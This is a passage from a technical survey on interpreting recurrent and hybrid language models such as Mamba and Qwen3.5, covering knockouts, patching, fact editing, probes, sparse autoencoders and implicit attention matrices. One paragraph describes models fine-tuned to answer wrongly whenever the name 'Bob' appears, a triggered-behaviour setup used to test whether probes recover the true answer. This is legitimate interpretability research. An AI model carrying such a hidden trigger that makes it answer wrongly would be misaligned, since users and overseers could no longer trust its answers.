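In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) zeroed the single entries anyway. They used 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, that every model in their main comparison completed correctly. For each fact, they cut the links from one group of tokens to the final token, where the model predicts the answer. Each cut covered nine consecutive layers because cutting the links in one layer often had little effect. They tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 at sizes from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and several Transformers.

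| Links cut to the final token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the subject ("Beats Music") | answer less likely, mainly in late-middle layers | same | same |
| from the relation ("is owned by") | matters in late layers | matters in late layers | matters in early layers |
| from the final token itself | less likely, then much more likely in the last layers | little effect | little effect |
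| from the first token of the text | little effect | little effect | strong effect |

The result for the subject is the most consistent, with the sensitive band about 70% of the way up the stack. It also holds if the cut leaks, because leaked information makes the measured drop too small, so a clear drop still shows that the direct links matter. If there is no drop, a leaky cut is weaker evidence, because the information may have travelled through a neighbouring token. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution puts some of "Music" into the vectors at "is" and "owned", so part of what the experiment attributes to the relation may be information about the subject. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain what the convolution and the gates do.

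They also devised a test with no counterpart in attention. Mamba's channels, the separate entries of its internal vector, forget at different rates, which are partly fixed by the trained weights. Cutting the connection between the subject and the final token in only the slowest-forgetting third of channels had almost the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the fastest third did little. This is expected if information about the subject has to be retained over several tokens before the model uses it, though they describe the analysis as correlational.

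In Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen's hybrids use, each token erases as well as writes, and this creates a difficulty that Mamba does not have. In the earlier example, the layer stored 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8), and reading with the first key then returned 9.4. Zeroing the second token's entry in the implicit matrix removes the value it wrote but not its erasure, so the state becomes (6.4, −4.8) and the first key returns 6.4. If the second token had never occurred, the first key would return 10, so this kind of knockout does not show what the layer would have done without the token.

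### Patching at a position

Activation patching usually assumes that information about a word stays at that word's token until a mixer moves it. For instance, researchers patch the vector at a name to find out where the model uses the name. In an attention layer, the key and value for a token come from the vector at that token alone. A short convolution inside a recurrent layer breaks this correspondence by mixing vectors from nearby tokens before the recurrence begins.

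In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers. Each prompt introduces three friends, then has two of them give something to an unnamed person, and the model must supply the third name. It gets about 96% of these right. When the researchers swapped in values from a prompt with different names, layer 39 mattered most, along with layer 0. The state of layer 39 seemed to store each name one token late, so either an earlier layer had already moved the names or layer 39's own convolution had. To find out which, they patched each slot of the convolution filter separately. The effect came from the slot that looks one token back, at the position just after the name, which suggests that layer 39's convolution moved the names.

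To replace one name with another, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then averaged the recurrence's input at the token after each name, using 50 to 100 examples per name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. A researcher who patched the same input at the name itself would probably have concluded that the layer ignored names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why the model shifts information about names by one token, but the first step of induction requires the same shift.

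The averages for the first three names in the prompt could be swapped with one another, but swapping them with the averages for the names repeated in the second sentence worked much less well. The convolution is too short to distinguish a first mention from a repeat, so some earlier layer must have marked the difference. Patching therefore located a bottleneck that is only part of the mechanism.

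Another of their experiments separates a recurrent layer's mixing of information between tokens from its work on each token separately. They replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution with values from the altered prompt, so that no layer could move the relevant information between tokens, and then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set. Layer 0 was in only 18% of them, although deleting it ruined the model's answers, so most of what it contributes to this task is work on each token separately. Deleting a layer removes this work as well as the mixing, so only blocking the mixing tests the layer's role in moving information between tokens.

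In a KV cache, a researcher can patch a single token by replacing only its key and value. The recurrent state at a given token contains whatever remains of all earlier tokens, so patching it with the state from another run replaces the layer's whole memory of the text. If the answer changes, the state contained something relevant, but the patch alone doesn't show which token it came from.

### Factual recall and fact editing

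At the level of the residual stream, positions stay more useful. Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba-2.8b on prompts such as one asking what sport Michael Jordan played, then replaced Jordan with Pelé and restored one vector at a time from the first run. They measured the share of the lost probability that came back:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

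Here each $p$ is the probability of the original answer, "basketball". A value of 1 means the single vector restored the answer completely, and 0 means it had no effect. Over 400 facts, the vector at the last token of the subject mattered up to layer 46. After that, the vector at the last token of the prompt restored the answer almost completely. Earlier work had found the same two sites in Transformers.

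Mamba's components only partly match a Transformer's. When a Transformer recalls a fact, its MLP outputs matter at the subject and its attention outputs matter at the end of the prompt. Mamba's recurrence behaved like attention, with strong effects only at the end, but no component acted only at the subject. The original Mamba has no MLPs, so a researcher looking for stored facts has no obvious component to examine first.

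ROME, the standard method for editing facts, treats a weight matrix as a table that returns a value for each key, and makes the smallest change that gives one subject a new value. In a Transformer, this is the last matrix in an MLP. Sharma and colleagues tried three matrices in each Mamba layer, on 2,000 invented facts: one feeding the convolution and recurrence, one feeding the gate, and one producing the layer's output. Edits to all three worked across a range of early and middle layers, and held when the question was reworded. The output matrix worked best. The gate matrix had looked promising because its effect was concentrated at the subject, but edits there failed abruptly in some middle layers, so finding where a component matters did not reliably show where to edit.

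These results come from a pure Mamba model, which has no separate MLPs. Most large hybrids, including Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, now have MLPs as well as recurrent layers, so they could store facts in the MLPs, as Transformers do. The successful edits to Mamba show that a recurrent layer can hold facts in its weights, but they don't show that it does so when the model also has MLPs.

### Comparing heads

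Researchers use head-level analysis to find the few attention heads that do a particular job. The method requires layers that divide into units of the same form, so that researchers can rank the units or switch them off one by one. Function vectors also require such units, because researchers build them by adding up the outputs of selected heads.

The original Mamba layer has no equivalent of attention heads. Each channel runs its own small recurrence, and all channels share the vectors that control writing and reading. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a substitute in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They used implicit attention matrices to weight the hidden states of each token, then selected the directions that varied most as the recurrence updated. Multiplying these directions by 5 or by 2 while the model ran raised scores by 8.27%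 on average across seven models and six benchmarks. The method is interesting as a way to improve a model, but it is a weak replacement for heads because it does not localise much. In a small Mamba, it selected 668 of the 768 directions (87%).

More recent recurrent layers do have heads. According to *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers with 16 heads each, and the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions have 24 layers with 32 heads each. Changing one number per head alters how fast that head forgets. The search by Siems and colleagues for the head that tracked swaps shows that head-level analysis can work well in these layers. But researchers cannot inspect a recurrent head as they would an attention head, because they can record its keys, gates and state, but none of these lists the tokens it used. They can rank recurrent and attention heads together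 by the damage from removing them, but this compares the heads' importance, not what they do.

### Methods that need only the residual stream

Other methods read or change the vector at one position, regardless of how it was produced. They assume that what matters to the output passes through the residual stream at some point. This is true in recurrent and convolutional models, since their layers add to a residual stream too.

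Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three such methods on Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens trains a simple linear map for each layer that turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. As in Transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. The method only requires layers that normalise their input and add their output to the stream, as in nearly every current language model. In Mamba's first layers, the lens returned the current token instead of a guess at the next one, because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce its predictions. This design choice is unrelated to recurrence.

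Steering also worked, with smaller effects. It adds to the stream a vector that separates examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. The largest change in the probability of any tested behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba-2.8b and 0.2 in a Transformer of similar size trained on the same data. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, steering had little effect on either model. Paulo and colleagues also changed behaviour by adding a vector to the recurrent state. Steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters what is written to the state at later tokens.

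For the third test, they fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They then trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead and checked whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the Transformer. Detecting that something was unusual was slightly harder in Mamba, with a score of 0.79 against 0.84 for the Transformer. They concluded that these tools work largely without modification. They did not test methods that trace circuits, and they excluded the hybrid StripedHyena because it has attention layers and so did not count as a recurrent network.

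Sparse autoencoders have since had much more success in models that mix layer types. The strongest case is Evo 2, a DNA model built on the convolution-attention design StripedHyena 2, which differs from an ordinary language model in both its layers and its data. *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire, working with the Arc Institute, trained sparse autoencoders on the stream at layer 26 using techniques from its work on language models. The features matched known biology. Some responded to the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out.

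Independent tests support the use of sparse autoencoders but suggest expecting less of single features. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Evo 2's features were more interpretable than the raw vectors in 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes), tested the one feature that Evo 2's developers had linked to prophages. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but noisily or in the wrong places in others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the true labels, against 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's vectors. That is a respectable score for a feature that nobody trained to detect prophages, but calling it a "prophage feature" overstates how reliably it identifies them.

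None of this shows what each type of mixer contributes, because by layer 26 the stream contains the sum of everything the layers below have added. A feature that marks the end of an exon might depend on the 7-position filters, the 128-position filters, the sequence-long filters or attention, and the autoencoder's output would be the same in each case. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* credits the convolutional layers of the first Evo model with most of the sequence processing and describes attention as a supplement. Testing a similar claim in Evo 2 would require intervening on the layers themselves. Much of the evidence also comes from one layer. In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, a separate group trained its own autoencoders to help filter out false reports of large DNA rearrangements, and used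 layer 26 because Goodfire had.

The same method now covers text hybrids. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released autoencoders for every layer of seven models, including attention-only Qwen3 models and hybrid Qwen3.5 models, all trained with one procedure. Each of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers has two autoencoders, which differ in how many features they may use at once, and 18 of those layers use Gated DeltaNet as their mixer. However, the team's two worked examples of steering used Qwen3. In one, suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped a model from slipping into Chinese. The release shows that the training procedure works on hybrids, but the steering examples do not establish that steering works equally well on them.

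A stream autoencoder also misses more in a recurrent layer than in an attention layer. Attention can retrieve only keys and values that the model computed from earlier stream vectors, and each stays in the cache unchanged. Someone who knows the features at every earlier token therefore knows what is available to a later query. A recurrent layer also computes what it writes from the stream, but it then weakens, merges and overwrites those writes. The stream features show the layer's input and output, but not what its state still holds in between. Autoencoders trained on the state itself are meant to recover that information.

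### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one output. Each node is a feature at a particular layer and token, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. To make the contributions add up, researchers replace the model with a simplified version that gives the same result on the input being studied. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, describes the three substitutions. Normalisation scales and attention weights are fixed at their values for that input, and transcoders (sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP) replace the MLPs, with a correction for their errors. Circuit-Tracer, the software library used in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), also treats attention weights as constant. *ADAG* (2026) describes a version that uses individual neurons instead of learned features and blocks contributions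 that pass through queries and keys.

When its attention weights are held fixed, an attention layer outputs a weighted sum of values, so a feature's contribution from one token to another can be calculated by multiplication. A graph built this way shows what a head moved between tokens, but not why it attended to those tokens.

The same method would work on Gated DeltaNet, because its state is a linear function of the values once the keys and gates are fixed. But while freezing attention hides only how the layer chooses which earlier tokens to read, freezing a recurrent layer also hides what each token overwrote, how strongly it wrote and how much it decayed the earlier state. Suppose the state holds 10 from one token, and the next token stores nothing but sets the decay gate to 0.1. The layer then returns 1. With the gate frozen, the first token gets credit for the whole 1 and the second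 gets none, although the second token reduced the output from 10 to 1.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid the freeze. They run the model twice on the same response, once with the real context and once with each context token replaced by an end-of-text marker. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the context tokens, letting attention weights, gates and memory all change. For a gate $a$ multiplying a state $S$, they split the change as

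$$\Delta(aS) = \bar{a}\,\Delta S + \bar{S}\,\Delta a$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs and a bar is the average of both. In the example, suppose that the masked run has an empty state and a gate of 1. The averages are 0.55 for the gate and 5 for the state. The first token then contributes 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 and the second contributes 5 × (−0.9) = −4.5, which add up to the actual output of 1. The second token now counts as working against the answer.

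The even split is a convention. Changing the state first and then the gate gives 10 and −9, and the opposite order gives 1 and 0. All three splits add up to the correct total, so we can't use the total to choose between them. We have to judge the method by whether its scores are useful.

On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, the method of Liang and colleagues mostly did better than FlashTrace, an earlier method. For questions that combine facts from several passages, it ranked all the necessary sentences within the top 30% of the text in 95.8% of cases, against 58.3% for FlashTrace. It also did better on 9 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how fast the response becomes improbable. However, that test replaces the deleted tokens with the same end-of-text marker that Liang and colleagues use for their comparison run, which may favour their method. The search for relevant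 sentences is better evidence because it does not depend on deletion. When a prompt asked for eight items at once, both methods found less than 15% of the relevant text within the amount they were allowed to select.

The result is a score for each input token, without the intermediate features that make an attribution graph informative. Nobody appears to have published a feature-level attribution graph for a hybrid language model. The methods needed to build one exist, since transcoders need only an MLP and the rule above handles the gates. But in the resulting graph, the recurrent state would still be a long chain of unnamed steps between two named features.

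### Removing a component creates unfamiliar states

Ablation seems to assume the least of these methods, because any component's output can be set to zero, but it still assumes that the rest of the model works normally afterwards. Later layers were trained on vectors from the intact model, and a vector with a piece missing may be unlike any of them. If the model then fails, the cause may be the loss of information it needed, or just an input unlike those it was trained on.

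Suppose a component always outputs either 4 or 6, and the difference tells later layers whether a noun is plural. Setting the output to 0 removes that information, but it also removes a constant of about 5 that later layers may rely on. Replacing the output with its average, 5, keeps the constant, but the component never outputs 5. Replacing a 4 with the 6 that the component outputs on a similar sentence changes only the information about whether the noun is plural, and later layers normally receive 6s. This is the reasoning behind resample ablation, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used for most of their experiments, and it is also why Sharma and colleagues replaced Jordan's name with Pelé's instead of adding random noise to it.

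The safer method detects only information that differs between the two prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that their version leaves intact any mixing between tokens that both prompts have in common. The method can also produce an unfamiliar combination of normal parts, such as a recurrent state from one text and a stream vector from another.

It can be hard to tell whether a knockout reveals what a layer does or creates an artifact. In Mamba Knockout, cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The last layer alone accounted for the jump. That layer might normally hold back confident predictions, or the cut might push the final vector outside its usual range and make the output extreme. Endy and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and they call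 knockout "not ecological" because it can put a model in such unusual states.

Zeroing one layer's output at a single token sends an unusual vector to the recurrent layers above, which write it into their states and carry it forward to later tokens. How long its effect lasts depends on the gates and the text. Under the delta rule, a later token with the same key can overwrite it completely, whereas in Mamba-2 it can only decay. The same ablation may therefore look serious in one passage and harmless in another. In hybrids with mixture-of-experts layers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a patch can also change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect combines the effects of the patched value and the changed routing.

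A small effect from removing a layer is no easier to interpret than a large one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed about half of Mamba's layers, taking out the least damaging layer at each step, with minimal loss of accuracy on their task, and got a similar result with GPT-2 Small. Some of those layers may do nothing for the task, while others may do work that the remaining layers can take over. Removing layers one by one does not distinguish between these cases.

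## Can every layer be rewritten as attention?

For any single text, almost every token mixer in current language models can be rewritten exactly as an attention-like table, with one weight for each pair of tokens, that turns the layer's inputs into its outputs. The knockout experiments on Mamba cut entries out of such a table. The table's usefulness is less clear, since layers with similar tables can follow different rules.

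### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the table for the original Mamba. Each channel of a Mamba layer receives one number $x_i$ per token and keeps a state $h_i$ of $N$ numbers:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives:

$$y_1 = C_1 B_1 x_1$$
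$$y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2$$
$$y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3$$

Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight of token $j$ in output $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k \right) B_j$$

These weights form the implicit attention matrix $\alpha$, which is zero above the diagonal. $C_i$ acts as the query and $B_j$ as the key. An ordinary attention score depends only on the two tokens it links, but $\alpha_{i,j}$ also depends on every token between them through the decays. Without a softmax, the weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

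Mamba also uses one step size to control both writing and forgetting. It computes the step size $\Delta_k$ from each token, sets $A_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$ with a negative learned $A$, and multiplies the write by the same $\Delta_k$. A token with a large $\Delta_k$ therefore writes strongly and erases much of the earlier state.

The same unrolling works for Gated DeltaNet, but each $A_k$ is now a full matrix, $a_k(I - b_k k_k k_k^\top)$, so the order of multiplication matters. In the earlier example, the layer stored 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8). For the query (1, 0), the weights on the two values are 0.64 and 0.6, so the output is 0.64 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 9.4, as before. The first weight is 0.64 instead of 1 because storing the second value erased part of the first.

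### Adding the convolution and the gates

This matrix covers only the recurrence. A Mamba layer first sends its input through a short convolution and an activation function, and afterwards multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, turned these steps into matrices too. The convolution becomes a matrix $M$ whose rows contain shifted copies of the filter. The activation, called SiLU, multiplies each number $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. For a given text these factors are known, so they can go on the diagonal of a matrix $Z$. The gate values go on the diagonal of another matrix, $W$. The whole layer is then

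$$y = W \alpha Z M x = Hx$$

Mamba-2 also normalises the gated output, which adds one more diagonal matrix at the front.

A three-token example shows why the extra matrices matter. Take one channel with a state of one number, a decay of 0.5 at the second token and a decay of 0.8 at the third. Let $B$, $C$, the gates and the activation factors all equal 1. The first token reaches the third output through both decays, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second token's weight is 0.8 and the third's is 1. Now add a convolution with the filter (1, 0.5), which adds half of the previous token to each input:

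$$\alpha M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row changes from (0.4, 0.8, 1) to (0.8, 1.3, 1). With the recurrence alone, the third token has the largest weight in its own output. Including the convolution gives the second token the largest weight, because it enters the state twice, at its own position and at half strength one position later. The activation can put the third token first again. For example, if its factor at the second position were 0.2 instead of 1, the row would be (0.48, 0.66, 1). The gate multiplies a whole row by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking within a channel, but it changes how much that channel counts in an average over channels.

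Griffin fits the same form with $H = W \alpha M$. Its recurrence multiplies the old state by $a_t$ and the new input by $\sqrt{1 - a_t^2}$, so a channel that keeps more of its old state takes in less of the new input. The version of RWKV that Zimerman and colleagues analyse weights each earlier value by the exponential of its key minus a penalty that grows with distance, where the penalty is subtracted before exponentiating, and then divides by the sum of the weights. Before the gate, the weights are therefore positive and add up to one, as in softmax attention, but the current token has no query to favour one earlier token over another.

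To get these formulas, Zimerman and colleagues leave out all bias terms and the linear maps at the two ends of each layer, which do not move information between tokens. For Mamba, they also leave out a direct path from the recurrence's input to its output, which would only add to the diagonal of $\alpha$. RWKV blends each token with the one before it, and they keep this blending for the keys and the gate but drop it for the values. This omission is more serious, because a blend of neighbouring tokens was enough to change the ranking in the example above.

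Convolutional layers also have a token-by-token matrix. For the gated short convolutions in LFM2, it is the filter matrix with one gate on each side, and each row has at most three nonzero entries. Ali and colleagues reserve the term "attention" for layers in which the input controls the mixing itself, so they would not count this one. They classify Hyena, an earlier convolutional design, as a fixed mixer with input-dependent gates around it. Every layer in the hybrids described so far therefore has a token-by-token matrix, but in some layers the content of the text has little effect on which tokens get weight.

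### Do the weights pick out the inputs that matter?

A model has many such matrices, so Ali and colleagues had to combine them before testing them. They averaged the matrices over the channels in each layer and then built three kinds of map. The raw map averages these layer averages. Rollout adds the identity matrix to each layer's average, to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Attribution first weights each layer's average by the gradient of the predicted class's score and sets negative results to zero.

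They tested the maps mainly on Vision Mamba, an image classifier that treats patches of an image as tokens. In one test, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are masked first. In another test, they checked how well the map overlapped with the object's outline. Zimerman and colleagues repeated the tests with the matrix for the whole layer.

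| Test | Map | Vision Mamba, recurrence only | Vision Mamba, whole layer | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels masked first (lower is better) | raw | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels masked first (higher is better) | raw | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
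| Overlap with the object, % (higher is better) | raw | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| | rollout | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| | attribution | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The two Vision Mamba columns are the most informative to compare because they differ only in the explanation, not the model. Counting the whole layer improved all nine scores. The Transformer column is harder to use because, as Ali and colleagues point out, such scores can rank explanations of one model but do not show that one model is more explainable than another. With their original maps, Vision Mamba scored lower than the Transformer in five of the six masking tests, including both tests where a low score is good and tests where it is bad. Ali and colleagues suggest that this may be because Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

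Zimerman and colleagues also removed one component of the matrix at a time and measured the overlap again. Removing the activation barely changed it, from 62.5% to 62.4%. Removing the gate lowered it to 55.8%, and removing the convolution lowered it to 50.6%. The recurrence alone reached 53.2%, so adding the gate without the convolution made the map worse. The short convolution was also the main obstacle in the knockout and patching experiments.

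The evidence from language models is more limited. In the conference version of *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) added tests on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They revealed the words of each question from most to least relevant and measured how quickly the correct answer became probable. Mamba with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.915, and Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, scored 0.909 with an established attribution method for Transformers. The whole-layer matrix raised Mamba's score to 0.934. When the least relevant words were removed first, it reduced the error in the model's output from 1.765 to 1.588. Both improvements are much smaller than those on images.

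Zimerman and colleagues also used the maps to write better prompts. They added important words identified in a 790-million-parameter Mamba as explanations to the worked examples in a prompt. On Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition test, the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 44.5% to 53.1% with the recurrence-only maps and to 56.2% with the whole-layer maps. Some of the first gain may come from having any explanation in the prompt, so the difference between 53.1% and 56.2% is better evidence for the new matrix.

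The maps that score best differ noticeably from the exact matrices. Ali and colleagues set negative values to zero, although the layer normally uses negative weights to compute its output. Without this step, the overlap of their attribution map with the object fell from 54.2% to 48.7%. The scores also depend on how channels are combined. For rollout, taking the mean over channels gave an overlap of 51.5%, the maximum 48.7% and the minimum 34.7%. Good scores therefore support the whole procedure, including these choices, rather than the algebra alone.

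Position in the sequence causes a further problem. Vision Mamba classifies an image from one special token, and Ali and colleagues found that the patches nearest this token in the sequence had the most influence on it. A decaying recurrence would produce this pattern whatever the image showed. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in VideoMamba, a video classifier. In one of its two scan directions, the first frame comes immediately before the classifier's readout. MambaLRP, an earlier method that passes shares of the output score backwards through the network, ranked the first of 16 frames highest in 67% of clips, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

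Their own method splits the state at the readout into one contribution per token, which is exact once the decays and the reading and writing vectors are fixed for the clip. It then passes credit back through the convolution's filter and divides each frame's score by a power of the amount that could have reached the readout from that position, regardless of the frame's content. The first frame still ranked highest in 28% of clips. With a small VideoMamba on COIN, a set of instructional videos, the method scored 0.298 on a masking test over time, against 0.253 for MambaLRP. MambaLRP did better on the spatial version of the test, scoring 0.564 against 0.467. The strongest argument for unrolling the recurrence may be that it takes little compute and memory. It needs a single forward pass and, in the leanest implementation for a larger VideoMamba, 0.06 GB of extra memory, where an optimised MambaLRP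 needs 7 GB. Storing a complete implicit matrix would lose this advantage, because its size grows with the square of the text length, but a single row takes little memory.

### The two forms of Mamba-2

Dao and Gu designed Mamba-2 so that the matrix would have a simpler form. Because each head has only one decay number $a_t$ per token, the decays separate from the match between query and key:

$$Y = (L \circ QK^\top) V, \qquad L_{i,j} = a_i \times a_{i-1} \times \dots \times a_{j+1}$$

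The circle means multiplication entry by entry, and $L$ is zero above the diagonal. Removing $L$ leaves attention without the softmax. $L$ shrinks each match between two tokens by the decay between them. Dao and Gu describe $L$ as a position signal that depends on the text's content and replaces the fixed position information in Transformers.

The recurrence and the matrix are two ways to compute the same function, a relation the Mamba-2 paper calls state space duality. The recurrence takes time proportional to the length of the text. The matrix takes time proportional to the square of the length but suits the hardware better. Mamba-2 therefore cuts the text into blocks, uses the matrix form inside each block and passes the state from one block to the next. All 64 or 128 channels of a Mamba-2 head share one matrix $\alpha$, whereas the original Mamba has one for every channel. The complete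 matrix $H$ still differs between channels because the convolution and the gate differ between them.

The title *Transformers are SSMs* is broader than the paper's result. Dao and Gu note in a footnote that the connection covers only certain kinds of attention, which excludes the softmax attention used in nearly all Transformers. They regard losing the softmax as partly a benefit, because softmax can push heads to put weight on tokens that do not matter, often the first in the text. This may be why cutting links to the first token hurt GPT-2 but not Mamba.

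For interpretation, the most useful part of the duality is the class of matrices it identifies. Dao and Gu prove that state-space models correspond to semiseparable matrices, which obey the rank limit described earlier, so no block below the diagonal can have a rank above the state size. Suppose a fourth token with a decay of 0.5 joins the three-token example, without the convolution. The third token's weights on the first two are 0.4 and 0.8, and the fourth token's are 0.2 and 0.4, so both pairs have a ratio of 1 to 2. Changing $C$ could scale the fourth row or flip its sign, but with a state of one number, the fourth token can never favour the first token if the third favoured the second. An attention head can do this. The limit on the state remains in the matrix as a limit on the rank of blocks below the diagonal, but it is not visible in a heat map of the weights.

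### Writing attention as a recurrence

Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, started from the opposite end and wrote attention as a recurrence. Their dynamical systems framework puts every layer in the form

$$h_i = \Lambda_i h_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i + D_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the input and $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix. Attention fits if its weights split into a function of the query times a function of the key, divided by a normalising number $\eta_i$. The state then accumulates the key functions times the values.

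Softmax attention splits in this way only with infinitely many terms. The exponential of $q^\top k$ equals the sum $1 + q^\top k + (q^\top k)^2/2 + \dots$, and each higher power needs products of more key entries in the state. So softmax attention is a linear recurrence with an infinite state, if a single state has to serve any query and any length of text. For one finite text, the cache holds everything attention needs, and the rank measure of Chattopadhyay and colleagues gives a finite state size. Sieber and colleagues found that linear attention, which has no softmax, came closer to softmax attention on a recall task as they enlarged its state.

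The framework also shows that layers scale their weights differently. In attention, each step of the recurrence removes the previous token's normalising number and applies the current token's, so the intermediate numbers cancel and only the current token's remains. In Mamba, the step size multiplies the write directly but enters the decay through an exponential. The step sizes therefore don't cancel, and each one continues to affect how much of the earlier text the layer retains.

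Sieber and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by giving linear attention a learned normalising number that depends on the input, as Mamba's step size does. Its average accuracy on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, rose from 53.5% to 58.1%. Softmax attention scored 56.0% and Mamba's recurrence 66.8%, so most of the gap to Mamba remained. In models with 70 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text, the change lowered perplexity from 17.4 to 16.4, while softmax attention reached 13.2. They also put Mamba's decay rule into a simplified LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, which improved its recall. These experiments are small, as Sieber and colleagues acknowledge, but they are a good use of the common form, which let the researchers find one component in which two layers differed and swap it to test whether it mattered.

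Unlike the matrix $H$, this form shows the size of the state and how the decays and writes depend on the input. But it covers less of the layer: it leaves out the short convolution, and Sieber and colleagues dropped two nonlinear functions to make the LSTM fit. Gated DeltaNet doesn't fit because $\Lambda_i$ must be diagonal, and erasing what is stored under one key mixes the entries of the state. Gated DeltaNet fits more naturally into frameworks that treat a layer as solving a regression problem at each token.

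### Does a shared form make architectures comparable?

Zimerman and colleagues present the implicit matrix as a way to compare Transformers and recurrent models on similar grounds. For one text, it can reasonably be used to examine, for example, how far back a layer reaches or how much a single token contributes. Drawing conclusions about the layer in general is more difficult.

The matrix depends on the input, so it describes one run of the model and doesn't show the rule that produced its entries. In the three-token example, the decay might be 0.5 because the second token is a comma, because it is a rare word, or because the layer always decays by that amount. Layers following these three rules would have the same $H$ on this text, but their matrices could differ on other text. The matrix also doesn't show what would happen if a token were removed. Like an attribution graph with frozen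 gates, it attributes to the token what it wrote but not the decay it caused.

Softmax attention weights also depend on the input, and removing a token changes the weights on all the others through the normalisation. But a researcher who has the queries and keys can recompute the weights after removing a token, because an attention layer compares each query with each key and then normalises. To do the same in a recurrent layer, the researcher needs the separate decays and write strengths, which are already multiplied together in $H$.

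Rewriting layers as attention also produces a great many matrices. Ali and colleagues compare a small Vision Mamba, with 384 channels per layer, to a Transformer with 3 heads per layer. The Mamba model has 128 times as many matrices per layer, or $128N$ times as many if the $N$ entries of each channel's state are counted separately. That is too many to inspect, so they are averaged. But an average over channels can show a moderate weight where half the channels have a large positive weight and the other half a smaller negative one.

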